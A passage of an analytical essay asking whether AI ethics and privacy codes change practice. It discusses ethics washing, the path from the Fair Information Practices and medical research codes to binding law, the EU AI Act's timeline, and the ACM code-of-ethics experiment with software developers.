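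Reputation could also change the result. If the public may find out, the company has to subtract the expected loss from a scandal, which is the probability of exposure multiplied by the loss. Holding back pays when this expected loss exceeds 10 million. With a one-in-four chance of exposure, a scandal would have to cost more than 40 million. With a one-in-twenty chance, it would have to cost more than 200 million, twice the value of the whole market. Reputation therefore works best where outsiders can easily see what a company does, and poorly for training data, which they seldom see. Mittelstadt adds that reputational risks matter only while the public remembers them.

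The loss also depends on the rival, because customers who leave need somewhere better to go. Suppose the expected loss is 15 million if the rival holds back, but only 2 million if the rival trains on conversations too. If the rival holds back, a company now earns 50 million by holding back too and 45 million by using the conversations. If the rival uses them, the company earns 43 million by doing the same and 35 million by holding back. Each company therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. A shared code could then change practice without enforcement by giving each company a reason to expect restraint from the other. But that expectation won't last long if neither company can check what the other trains on.

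*Incentives and ethics*, an economics paper, concludes that more ethical firms are likely to have a smaller market share when something constrains prices and a larger one when the market sets them. It seems plausible that free apps count as a case of constrained prices, since their price is stuck at zero. If so, companies that respect privacy would tend to have a smaller share of the market where people have the least bargaining power.

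Employees can also put pressure on a company. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US military AI project, after its staff protested in 2018, and Hagendorff thinks we shouldn't underestimate how much a company's fear for its reputation influences such decisions. But Google published its AI principles only after the protests had begun, so the episode is stronger evidence of the power of employees than of a code. Mittelstadt finds some hope in protests at Google, but warns that people who put the public interest before their employer often suffer serious personal consequences.

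A code can be enforced without the state. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* (2021), Marchant cites stem cell research, where scientists who want to publish in the top journals have to show that they followed agreed voluntary standards. Insurers could do something similar for privacy by refusing to cover companies that ignore a recognised code. Marchant thinks soft law works better when every company has a reason to follow it, and he concedes that AI often poses the harder problem of getting companies to follow guidelines that reduce their profits. Privacy guidelines that require companies to give up training data pose this problem.

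### Ethics washing and the charge of delay

Critics speak of "ethics washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", when an organisation uses ethics codes to look responsible, or to put off regulation, without changing its conduct. Metzinger (2019), a philosopher who sat on the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, defined it more narrowly in slides for the European Parliament as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. This definition depends on intent, so a company can be guilty of ethics washing even if the law arrives on time.

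Wagner (2018) complained in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that policymakers who were unable or unwilling to regulate treated ethics as the easy option. His main example is the Royal Free project, in which Google DeepMind received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. At a conference, a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved and, by Wagner's account, blamed the British government for the data sharing. These are one person's remarks on one panel, but they show how a company can use a reputation for ethics to answer a legal complaint.

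Wagner also objected to the European Commission's plan to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is already law and includes a right to the protection of personal data. Wagner argued that restating the Charter's contents as ethics would give people "potential" rights that they can't claim in court and that the Commission would make binding only after enough public violations.

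Molavi Vasse'i, a lawyer, made a similar objection to the finished guidelines. The guidelines present some requirements as non-binding even though data protection law already makes them binding, and she feared that companies would take this as a sign that the law had weakened. She acknowledged that the guidelines include an instruction to obey all existing law, but she thought the publicity around them gave a different impression, because the organisers of the first European AI assembly, in June 2019, named the panel on regulation "50 shades of self-regulation". Her worry is reasonable, but she gives no example of a company that used the guidelines to excuse a breach of data protection law, and a court would be unlikely to accept that excuse.

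The way the expert group wrote the guidelines gives critics further evidence. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies, and that lobbying associations brought the industry's share up to half. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, found it remarkable that the group had no academic expert on data protection. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the retailer Zalando, had the task of drawing up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included scoring citizens and automatically identifying people by their faces, both serious threats to privacy. Industry members pressed the group to drop the term, and the final text uses "concerns" and "tensions" instead. In extracts published as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls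 the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject.

Metzinger was on the losing side of that argument, so his account may be one-sided, but Pachl's agrees with it. Together they make a good case that industry weakened a code. Whether the code then delayed a law is a separate question. The most direct evidence of a delay is that the group paused its discussion of legislation in November 2018, for fear that the guidelines would be late, and had not resumed it when the guidelines came out in April. Klöver and Fanta remark that this suited the technology companies well. But the group was working on advisory recommendations, not a bill. The pause may have made the recommendations worse, but it doesn't seem to have delayed them, since the Commission wanted them by June 2019 at the latest and Molavi Vasse'i records that the group published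 them on 26 June.

It is harder to judge whether binding rules would have come sooner without the guidelines. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years after the guidelines, and the final law prohibits some forms of social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition. A critic can say those two years were lost, while a defender can reply that two years is quick for getting from an ethics document to a proposed statute, and that the law restored some of the deleted red lines and added penalties.

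Law might have been slow even without voluntary codes. Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, expected only sporadic and piecemeal regulation of AI over the following few years, with soft law filling most of the gap. He also points to nanotechnology, which some people in the mid-2000s insisted only binding law could govern. By 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it. The example is inconclusive, because voluntary rules might have helped keep such a law off the agenda.

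Better evidence that codes delay legislation would be a bill that legislators shelved while citing the industry's codes, or a pair of similar countries in which the one with fewer codes legislated first. Wagner, Metzinger and Molavi Vasse'i offer neither. Hagendorff and Mittelstadt both argue, plausibly, that self-regulation gives legislators a reason not to act, but it may have made no difference to legislators who weren't going to act anyway.

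The charge is weakest for privacy in Europe. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, before most AI ethics codes existed, so the codes can't have delayed it. They could at most have delayed rules specific to AI or diverted effort from enforcing the GDPR. The charge is more plausible in the United States, where the federal government long relied on companies to regulate themselves on privacy.

Supporters of soft law come close to conceding that companies adopt codes to avoid binding rules. *Soft law 2.0* lists the wish to avoid inflexible binding rules among companies' incentives to comply, and cites the video game publishers who created a rating system to keep the government out of their industry. The harm from delaying a law depends partly on whether the codes work. People would lose little by waiting if a privacy code protected them as well as a law would, but if companies ignore the code, people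 have neither protection.

Munn thinks codes also do harm by using up money and staff that could have gone to more effective work, such as auditing. That is true only if organisations would otherwise have done that work, and a company that likes its ethics code because nobody enforces it probably wouldn't have.

Technology companies are still accused of ethics washing. Biopolitical Philosophy's polemic *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) argues that they typically hire ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest projects while refusing any change that would slow development or reduce profits. It even calls it naïve to think that such companies have a legitimate interest in ethics.

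Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that ethics washing is on the rise but thinks it is also a mistake to dismiss ethics wholesale, which she calls "ethics bashing". She sees moral philosophy as a way of inquiring into which policies are better, including whether companies should regulate themselves at all. People who engage in ethics bashing treat it instead as a communications strategy, a rival to political action, or ivory-tower theorising. The critics need this kind of inquiry too, because anyone who wants the law to stop companies training on private messages, even with the names removed, has to explain what is wrong with the practice, and existing law won't provide the whole answer.

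Metzinger seems to agree. In his slides he calls for binding rules, but he also proposes spending 12.5% of the investment in AI on a European ethics hub and a network across the continent's universities. When the Commission moved towards legislation with a White Paper in February 2020, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the expert group, complained that the paper contained almost no ethics, according to a summary by Peschl.

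Bietti, however, defends moral inquiry, not any particular company's principles. A company could employ excellent philosophers and still ignore its own code. Wagner suggests minimum conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously. The organisation should involve the people affected early and regularly, submit to independent outside oversight, and explain how it reaches its decisions. It should keep to a stable list of standards that it can justify, and it must not use ethics as a substitute for rights. It should also state how its commitments relate to the law and what happens when the two conflict, the question the DeepMind ethics team member avoided.

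## How privacy principles have become binding over decades

A third position is that AI ethics codes change practice, but only years later, when legislators, standards bodies and professions take up the principles and attach penalties to them. If this is right, a critic who inspects a company three years after it adopted a code will be correct to report little change, but will have looked too early to see the code's full effect. Supporters can point to three sets of principles that became binding: the Fair Information Practices, the rules for medical research on people, and the EU expert group's guidelines.

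### From a US committee report to the GDPR

In the early 1970s Elliot Richardson, the US Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, appointed a committee to study what happens when organisations keep records about people on computers. Most of its members probably felt no urgency at first, but they grew more worried as they heard from over 100 witnesses. Their report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), contains the original Fair Information Practices. Under these, no organisation should keep a secret system of personal records. People should be able to find out what their records contain and how the organisation uses them, correct mistakes, and stop the organisation from using the data for another purpose without their consent. The organisation should make sure the data is reliable and guard against misuse.

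The committee asked Congress to make its code law, with criminal penalties, injunctions and a right to sue for punitive damages, because it thought managers needed "strong incentives" to respect privacy. In the meantime, the committee urged private organisations to adopt the safeguards "by whatever means are appropriate". That interim request is much more like a modern AI ethics code than the main proposal is.

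Congress acted quickly, but only on the government's own records. The Privacy Act became law on December 31, 1974, about a year and a half after the report, and applied to federal agencies from September 1975. In *History of the Privacy Act of 1974*, Bushkin and Schaen (1975) match each of the five principles to a provision of the Act. For example, the ban on secret systems became a requirement that agencies publish a notice of every system of records each year.

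The rule on reuse became weaker as it passed into law. The committee's detailed version allowed only uses within the stated purposes "as reasonably understood by the individual", unless the person explicitly consented to more. Under the Act, an agency needs written consent only to disclose information for a use that is "not compatible" with the original purpose. European law later adopted a similar compatibility test. A woman who wrote to a support chat about a late parcel would not have expected her messages to be used to train a language model, so under the 1973 wording the company would need her explicit consent. Under a compatibility test, the company can argue that it doesn't need her consent.

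Congress put off deciding whether the Act's principles should apply to private companies. It set up a commission to recommend how far, if at all, they should, as the Privacy Protection Study Commission explains in *The Privacy Act of 1974*. No general federal law followed. Unlike other industrialised countries, the United States has many narrower laws instead, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *A Review of the Fair Information Principles*. American companies still had principles they could follow. In *Fair Information Practice Principles*, published in 1998, the US Federal Trade Commission described a quarter of a century of reports, guidelines and model codes about personal information.

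The principles became binding on European companies more gradually. In 1980 the OECD issued guidelines that expanded them into the eight principles King and Meinhardt list. These limit what data an organisation may collect and how it may use the data. The organisation must also state its purpose, keep the data accurate and secure, be open about its practices, let people see and challenge their records, and answer for following the rules. The guidelines were soft law, so the principles remained voluntary for almost everyone except the American agencies they already bound. The EU then wrote similar principles into its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which member states had to turn into national law by October 1998. The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 to make those national laws more uniform and easier to enforce.

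Data minimisation, the rule that AI developers now find hardest to follow, took about forty years to reach its current form. The five principles of 1973 put no general limit on what an organisation could collect, and the committee admitted that its approach gave no basis for deciding in advance which data to record. Because it saw records as serving both the organisation and the person, it gave people a say in the procedure. The OECD added that collection should have limits. The 1995 directive required data to be "not excessive" for its purpose, and the GDPR requires it to be "limited to what is necessary".

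The 1973 American committee considered a federal agency that would license computer systems holding personal data, but rejected it as complicated, costly and unlikely to win public support. Sweden created such an agency by law that same year, and the German state of Hesse had passed a data protection law in 1970, before the American committee first met. European data protection law, including its use of regulators, therefore has its own origins, although much of its vocabulary comes from the American principles.

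Making a principle law does not make it adequate. In *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles* (2006), the law professor Fred Cate documents what he considers substantial inadequacies in the principles, at least as countries have implemented them. For AI, part of the problem is that the ideas are old. The committee wrote about records, which someone can look up and correct, but a language model that has memorised a person's phone number has no such record to open.

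### From the Nuremberg Code to compulsory review

Mittelstadt compares AI development with today's medicine, which has licences, committees and penalties. Medical research had principles long before it had most of these.

The Nuremberg Code dates from August 1947, when American judges included it in their judgment on 23 German doctors and officials. The first of its ten points makes the voluntary consent of the subject "absolutely essential". Germany had issued guidelines in 1931 that required consent for experiments, but they did not stop the atrocities. Although a court issued the new code, it gave no one the job of applying it to later research, and many American researchers thought of it as a code for Nazis.

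In 1964 the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki. The declaration is a closer parallel to an AI ethics code than the Nuremberg Code is, because a profession wrote it for its own members and had no power to punish them. It was also more lenient. A guardian could consent for someone who was legally unable to, and a doctor who combined research with treatment had to obtain consent only "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology".

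Two years later Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, published 22 examples of unethical research in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In one, researchers injected live cancer cells into elderly hospital patients without telling them what the cells were. In another, researchers deliberately infected children at an institution for the disabled with hepatitis. Beecher had started with 50 examples, only two of which mentioned consent. He picked the cases because they were bad, so they don't show how common such research was. Most of the work predated the Declaration of Helsinki, so it is better evidence about the Nuremberg Code. Nearly twenty years after the Code, respected researchers were doing these things and publishing the results in good journals, which suggests that they did not expect to get into trouble. Even so, Beecher thought a conscientious and compassionate investigator was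 a more reliable safeguard than rules or consent.

The first broad check on research in the United States began in February 1966, when the Public Health Service started requiring a committee at the researcher's institution to review a study before the service would fund it. But the service kept running its own Tuskegee syphilis study, which had begun in 1932, and a panel that reviewed the study in 1969 let it continue. The study ended only after a journalist exposed it in 1972. In July 1974, Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions seeking federal health research money to have a review board.

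The 1964 Declaration of Helsinki took mainly the requirement of consent from the Nuremberg Code. The code had made the individual researcher responsible for checking that consent was genuine, and neither document required review by a committee. The declaration had required consent before the law did, but its 1975 revision added independent review only after American funders and legislators had made it compulsory. The revision also told researchers to take every precaution to respect the subject's privacy.

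The best-known principles of medical ethics were published in 1979, five years after ethical review became compulsory. The 1974 Act had created a national commission to work out the ethics of research on people. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Report and Recommendations* (1978), which deals with review boards, lists Tom Beauchamp, who also defends the generality of principles, as the commission's staff philosopher. The commission's Belmont Report set out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice in 1979. The same year, a textbook by Beauchamp and James Childress set out the four principles that AI codes resemble. Medical ethics is therefore an imperfect precedent for expecting AI principles to become binding, because some medical principles came after the law.

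### From the EU guidelines to the AI Act

The EU expert group's guidelines are a more direct test, because they concern AI and include a privacy principle. The group published them in April 2019, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The memorandum that accompanied the Commission's proposal states that the requirements for high-risk systems derive from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Recital 27 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 27*, also names all seven of the group's principles and describes them as non-binding. This proves little about influence, because a recital can be a courtesy to earlier work.

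High-risk systems are those that can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights, such as software that sorts job applications. Their developers must make human oversight possible, make the system accurate and robust, explain it to the organisations that use it, govern the training data and keep technical records. These duties correspond to the group's principles on oversight, robustness, transparency, data governance and accountability. The group also recommended assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights. Nathalie Smuha's commentary on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, explains that public authorities that use high-risk systems must now make this assessment, as must organisations that use them to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices. The Act gives less force to the principle on society and the environment, mostly encouraging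 more voluntary codes.

Recital 27 of the AI Act defines the principle of "privacy and data governance" as following existing privacy and data protection rules while using data of high quality and integrity. The data quality part became new duties for training data, which mostly concern errors, gaps and bias. The privacy part added almost nothing, because the GDPR already covered ordinary personal data and the AI Act leaves the GDPR in place.

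The Act's clearest new privacy protections are among its prohibitions. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists eight that took effect in February 2025, including bans on social scoring, indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. These bans go further than the guidelines, which industry members of the expert group had managed to soften on social scoring.

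On one point the law gives developers more room to use sensitive data, which settles part of the conflict between fairness and privacy. The AI Act originally let developers of high-risk systems use data on matters such as ethnicity or health to check models for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, extends this permission to other developers and to organisations that use AI systems. They may use the data only if alternatives such as synthetic or anonymised data will not work. They must not pass it on and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. People can disagree with this compromise, but it specifies what engineers may do, which the codes did not.

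Most of the duties that derive from the guidelines do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but the July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the duties because the technical standards developers need were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will supervise the rules.

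Some systems will be exempt for longer. A company that puts a CV-sorting program on the market in November 2027 can keep selling the same version after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

One ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, became binding much faster. It covers AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Legislators added the ban in the July amendment, less than five months before it applied, and justified it by the spread of "nudification" apps rather than by the 2019 guidelines. When the harm is obvious and the public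 is angry, a privacy rule can apparently become law without first spending years as an ethical principle.

### How long the principles took

The delay depends heavily on which duty is chosen as the end point. The table measures from publication of the principles to the date a duty applied or is due to apply. For the AI Act's first prohibitions, the end date is August 2025, when fines for breaking them became possible.

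| Principles | Binding duty | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| US committee report, July 1973 | Privacy Act for US federal agencies, September 1975 | 2 years 2 months |
| US committee report, July 1973 | Deadline for national laws under the EU directive, October 1998 | 25 years 3 months |
| US committee report, July 1973 | GDPR, May 2018 | 44 years 10 months |
| Nuremberg Code, August 1947 | US National Research Act, July 1974 | 26 years 11 months |
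| Declaration of Helsinki, June 1964 | US National Research Act, July 1974 | 10 years 1 month |
| EU guidelines, April 2019 | First AI Act prohibitions, with fines, August 2025 | 6 years 4 months |
| EU guidelines, April 2019 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, December 2027 | 8 years 8 months |

The 25-year figure runs to the deadline for every member state to have a law, and several had one long before. The GDPR mostly strengthened existing duties, so 45 years overstates how long Europeans waited for any protection. Two years is too optimistic for AI, because the Privacy Act covers only the government's own files. The AI Act has been quicker than most of the other examples, but its first fines still came more than six years after the guidelines. That is well beyond the first few years in which a company might follow or ignore a new code.

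A long delay also does more harm with AI than with filing systems. An agency that came under the Privacy Act in 1975 could correct its old records, but a developer that trained a model on people's messages in 2020 can't easily remove them from the model when a law takes effect. The developer may also have used that model's output to train the next one.

### Why three successes do not give a rate

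These cases are well known because the principles became law, so the sample leaves out the many principles that never did. In 2012 the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights with seven principles, including limits on collection, but Congress never enacted it. A decade later Congress also failed to pass the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which relied heavily on the Fair Information Practices. The German guidelines of 1931 are another example.

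Gutierrez and Marchant's database has 634 voluntary programmes for AI. The success rate would be under half a percent if three of them eventually led to binding rules, and nearly a third if 200 did. Three successes picked from history are consistent with either rate. The average delay between principle and law has a similar flaw, because it includes only principles that have already become law. A principle from 1980 that becomes law in 2040 would raise the average, but nobody can include it yet.

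None of the three cases began with a company's own code, either. A government committee, a court, a doctors' association and a group appointed by the European Commission wrote the original principles, and two of these bodies did so to help prepare public rules. Legislators may well borrow from a company's privacy principles, but these cases include no example of that.

Scandals and trade concerns may also have led to the laws, alongside the principles. APDU's *Primer on Privacy* (2026) connects the Privacy Act with the Watergate break-in, J. Edgar Hoover's files on politicians and proposals to pool personal data across agencies, although it also credits the 1973 report. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* says that Congress wanted to curb the illegal surveillance that Watergate had exposed. The Tuskegee syphilis study similarly led to laws on medical research.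 In Europe, trade mattered more. The full title of the OECD's 1980 guidelines refers to "Transborder Flows of Personal Data", and governments worried that differing national laws would obstruct those flows. The AI Act's legal basis is the EU's power to make rules for its internal market.

Watergate can explain why legislators acted in 1974, but not what they wrote. The scandal involved burglary, wiretaps and political enemies, and it did not imply that citizens should be able to correct mistakes in their benefits files. The 1973 report proposed that, and the Act includes it. Congress might have found similar ideas elsewhere, since committees had been holding hearings on computers and privacy since 1965, but the five principles match the Act so closely that the report probably shaped its contents. The Commission's own account supports the same conclusion for the AI Act's high-risk duties.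 The argument is weaker for medicine, where compulsory review did not come from the Nuremberg Code. The most plausible version of the third position is therefore that principles can determine much of what a law contains, while scandals and trade have more to do with whether and when it is passed.

### What experts expected in 2020

In the summer of 2020 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether most AI systems would follow ethical principles focused primarily on the public good by 2030. Of the 602 who answered, 68% said no. The results appeared the following year as *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm*.

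The respondents made this forecast before ChatGPT existed and before the Commission had proposed the AI Act. The organisers had invited them, and they chose whether to reply, so the 68% does not represent experts in general. The question is also a poor measure of privacy, because a company could build a chatbot purely for profit, comply fully with the GDPR and never train on a private message, and a respondent could still fairly say that the chatbot was not focused on the public good.

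Many respondents told the Pew Research Center that competition drives AI developers and that moral concerns come second. The technology writer Alexandra Samuel expected a race to the bottom without enforceable international agreements. Glenn Edens, a professor of management, observed that bad things typically have to happen before anyone writes rules into law, which fits Watergate, Tuskegee and the nudification apps. Amali De Silva-Mitchell, a consultant on internet governance, complained that standards "came too late for the hundreds of AI applications already rolled out" and predicted that nobody would rebuild them. Six years later, the EU exempted unchanged older systems in its revised timetable.

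## Whether reading a code changes a developer's decisions

Until legislators turn a privacy principle into law, it works only if the people who build AI systems act on it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) is probably the most direct test of whether a code influences them. It compared the decisions of software developers who had been shown the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code of ethics with those of developers who had not. The code covers all computing work, including AI. The ACM (2018) had just revised it for the first time since 1992, and the full text asks members to collect only the minimum personal information a system needs. Many AI ethics codes are vaguer than that, so it would be a bad sign for them if the ACM code did not change developers' decisions.

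The participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who received extra credit, and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each imagined joining a fictional company as a lead developer. McNamara and colleagues randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 78 read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text. The other 90 read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture.

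All participants then went through 11 scenarios in random order. For each one, they chose which of two actions they would take or said they were unsure. Most scenarios came from questions developers had posted on an online forum, on subjects such as user data, code quality and honesty towards customers. McNamara and colleagues favoured dilemmas that people in a pilot study had disagreed about, because a code can't change decisions much when the answer is obvious.

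None of the scenarios showed a statistically significant difference (one larger than chance would readily produce) among either students or professionals. The team tracked whether the students opened the code or spent at least thirty seconds on the page about the company. The result was the same without the two students who did neither.

The control group had also been told that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics, which may have its own effect. Kaptein and Schwartz's *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* describes a 1979 experiment in which 165 business students decided whether to pay kickbacks. Students who had received a letter from the company's president supporting ethical behaviour acted more ethically than those whose letter did not mention it. If the sentence about the company's standards worked in the same way,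 it would have improved the control group's answers, and the experiment would have measured only what the code added. That is the right comparison for a company that already talks about ethics, but it is less useful for predicting what would happen at a company that had never raised the subject.

### The scenario about user data

One of the 11 scenarios concerned the collection of user data, and the answers were as follows.

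| | Option A | Unsure | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the code | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Students who did not | 15 | 7 | 12 |
| Professionals who saw the code | 15 | 5 | 29 |
| Professionals who did not | 22 | 8 | 26 |

Among students and professionals combined, 44 of the 78 people who saw the code chose option B (56%), compared with 38 of the 90 who did not see it (42%). The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 29, so the results are compatible with both no effect and quite a large one.

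The published counts do not show whether the code made developers more careful with personal data, because the paper labels the answers only A and B and leaves their wording to the supplementary material. B is the more scrupulous choice in the two scenarios where the paper gives enough detail to tell, which is a weak hint that B is also the option that protects privacy here. If B was instead the option to collect more data, the 14-point difference would suggest that the code made developers less careful.

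This is also only one of eleven scenarios, and singling it out after seeing the results is likely to mislead. Even if the code had no effect, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one of the eleven comparisons showed a gap this large. The scenario about a developer's responsibility to report a problem has an equally large gap in the other direction. In that scenario, 14 of the 78 participants who saw the code chose option B, compared with 29 of the 90 who did not see it. With students and professionals combined, that difference would be significant by the usual test if it were the only one tested. But if the code had no effect, eleven tests would still produce at least one significant result about 43% of the time, which is why McNamara and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran.

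### Whether the effect is "almost zero"

According to Hagendorff, the experiment's main finding is that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero" and that they do not change the behaviour of technology professionals. McNamara and colleagues concluded only that they had found no evidence that the code influences decisions, and they warned that more participants might yield significant results. NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), contains both versions. The headline makes the stronger claim, while in the text Murphy-Hill says that the team was "unable to find any effect".

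The two claims are far apart because the experiment was small. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. If the code affected only one scenario, the correction for multiple tests would raise this threshold to about 36 points. Suppose that reading the code raised the share of professionals who would refuse to collect unnecessary data from 50% to 60%. That would be very worthwhile for a few minutes' reading, but an experiment of this size would miss it more than 80% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 400 people in each group.

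The true effect could be almost zero, but the data don't show that it is. Among professionals in the user-data scenario, the confidence interval runs from 6 percentage points fewer choosing option B to 32 points more. The experiment is better evidence against a very large effect, because if reading a code once made most careless developers careful, at least some of the scenarios should have shown it.

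Hagendorff's statement is also about behaviour, but the participants only reported what they would do. The real effect could be smaller, because someone who refuses to collect data in a questionnaire may agree to collect it when a product is late. It could also be larger, because an engineer in a real meeting can cite the code to persuade her manager, while the participants had nobody to persuade. A single session also cannot test Seger's idea that codes gradually build a culture of responsibility among developers. It can test the simpler hope that developers will decide differently once they have read the principles, and the result for that hope is discouraging.

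Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) also cite the experiment in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, among studies that they believe show that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. They argue that developers need regulation. That may be true, but a null result from 168 people is weak evidence for it.

A larger replication with AI developers, a privacy code and a control group that hears nothing about ethics would settle much of this question, but none seems to have appeared by late 2026.

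### The students who remembered Volkswagen

Students' decisions did differ clearly in one comparison in the experiment, but it was unrelated to the code. Volkswagen had programmed some of its diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and pollute less during it, and one scenario asked participants whether they would write similar software. After the questionnaire, participants could mention any news stories they had recognised, and 19 of the 63 students named the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 had agreed to write the cheating software, while the published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 had. A gap this large would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time.

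The code made no visible difference in the same scenario. Of the 78 people who had seen it, 26 (33%) chose to write the cheating software, compared with 28 of the 90 (31%) who had not. The professionals were more willing than the students, and 42 of the 105 professionals (40%) chose to write it.

McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if someone helped them connect their own choices to notorious cases. For privacy, researchers could describe the Cambridge Analytica scandal to developers before asking what they would do with a dataset. The idea is worth testing, but the evidence for it is weak. In *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, a short review of the paper, Anandayuvaraj (2022) points out that the sample was small. Only one professional mentioned Volkswagen, so the finding rests entirely on students.

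Knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, either, so students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, such as caring more about what companies do. Because the question about news stories came last, a student who had refused to write the software may also have been more inclined to mention the scandal as the reason.

### What research on business codes adds

Companies had codes of conduct long before they had AI ethics codes, and researchers have studied them far more often. Kaptein and Schwartz found 79 empirical studies of whether such codes work. In 35% of them the code was effective, in 16% the effect was weak, in 33% there was no significant relationship, and in 14% the results were mixed. One study found that codes could be counterproductive. (The total involves some double counting, since a single 1987 study by Mathews appears under weak, absent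 and mixed effects.)

About half of these studies found at least a weak benefit, which is more encouraging than Hagendorff's "almost zero". But such a tally gives a small study that missed a real effect as much weight as a large one that found it. The ACM experiment would count as one more study that found no significant relationship.

The results also depend on how researchers looked for an effect. In 61% of the studies, they asked people what they thought happened in practice, and questionnaires generally produced more favourable results than other methods. In a 1980 survey, for example, 91% of managers were satisfied with their own company's code, but their satisfaction doesn't show that it changed anyone's conduct. Studies of students tended to produce less favourable results. Kaptein and Schwartz think this may be because many of them tested decisions immediately after students had read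 a code, which they call "a rather simplistic approach". The ACM experiment used much the same approach, so its disappointing result was partly to be expected.

Few researchers used records of actual behavior. Mathews studied 485 American manufacturers and the civil actions that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980, and found that codes made a slight, nonsignificant difference. That comparison could hide a benefit, because a company that expects legal trouble has an extra reason to adopt a code.

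Kaptein co-wrote a study with a more hopeful result. Six months after Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands introduced a code, damage to its vehicles had fallen by 25%. Defenders of AI ethics codes need evidence of this kind of short-term change in practice. But the study covers only one employer, and damage may have fallen for other reasons. Vehicle damage is also much easier to notice than the unauthorized reuse of a dataset.

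Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, improved on the tally by combining effect sizes and giving more weight to more precise studies. She found that codes had a positive and significant effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top management. This conflicts with the meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites, in which the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect. Her data were rough, since she had to approximate the effect size in 29 of 36 studies and could use only six studies to assess enforcement.

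Both meta-analyses found that enforcing a code helps. Their results for codes alone may differ because a company that adopts a code often also introduces training, a hotline and disciplinary rules. Researchers who record only whether the company has a code can then mistake the effects of these other measures for effects of the code.

Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, tried to separate some of these influences. The existence of a code explained very little of the unethical behaviour observed at work. The share explained rose to 32% in a model that also included the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and how far senior and local managers made it part of the organisation. However, the 32% does not measure what better communication would achieve, because a conscientious manager might promote the code and also run a department that would have behaved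 well without it.

Kaptein and Schwartz describe an exercise in which students worked through a manager's in-tray. The results suggested that codes had an impact only when sanctions came with them. They also describe a 1994 study by the Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit group, which found that a code alone worsened employees' perceptions of ethical behaviour at their workplace, while a code backed by ethics training and an ethics office improved them. Perhaps employees who receive only a code conclude that management isn't serious. Sanctions in this research generally mean discipline by the employer, so the favourable results don't show what an outside check would add.

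Ethics training doesn't always affect decisions. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a paper on computer science students' job searches, describes an earlier study of students on a computing ethics course at an American university. Few of them referred to the ethical theories from the course when making their decisions. Worked cases may be more useful than theories. The ACM publishes some to accompany its code, including one about a researcher named Quinn, whose tool links anonymised public data sets. Quinn finds a bug that sometimes merges several people's records into one person's, but the team treats it as low priority. Discussing what Quinn should do is much closer to an AI developer's job than reading the words "respect privacy", but McNamara and colleagues tested only the effect of reading.

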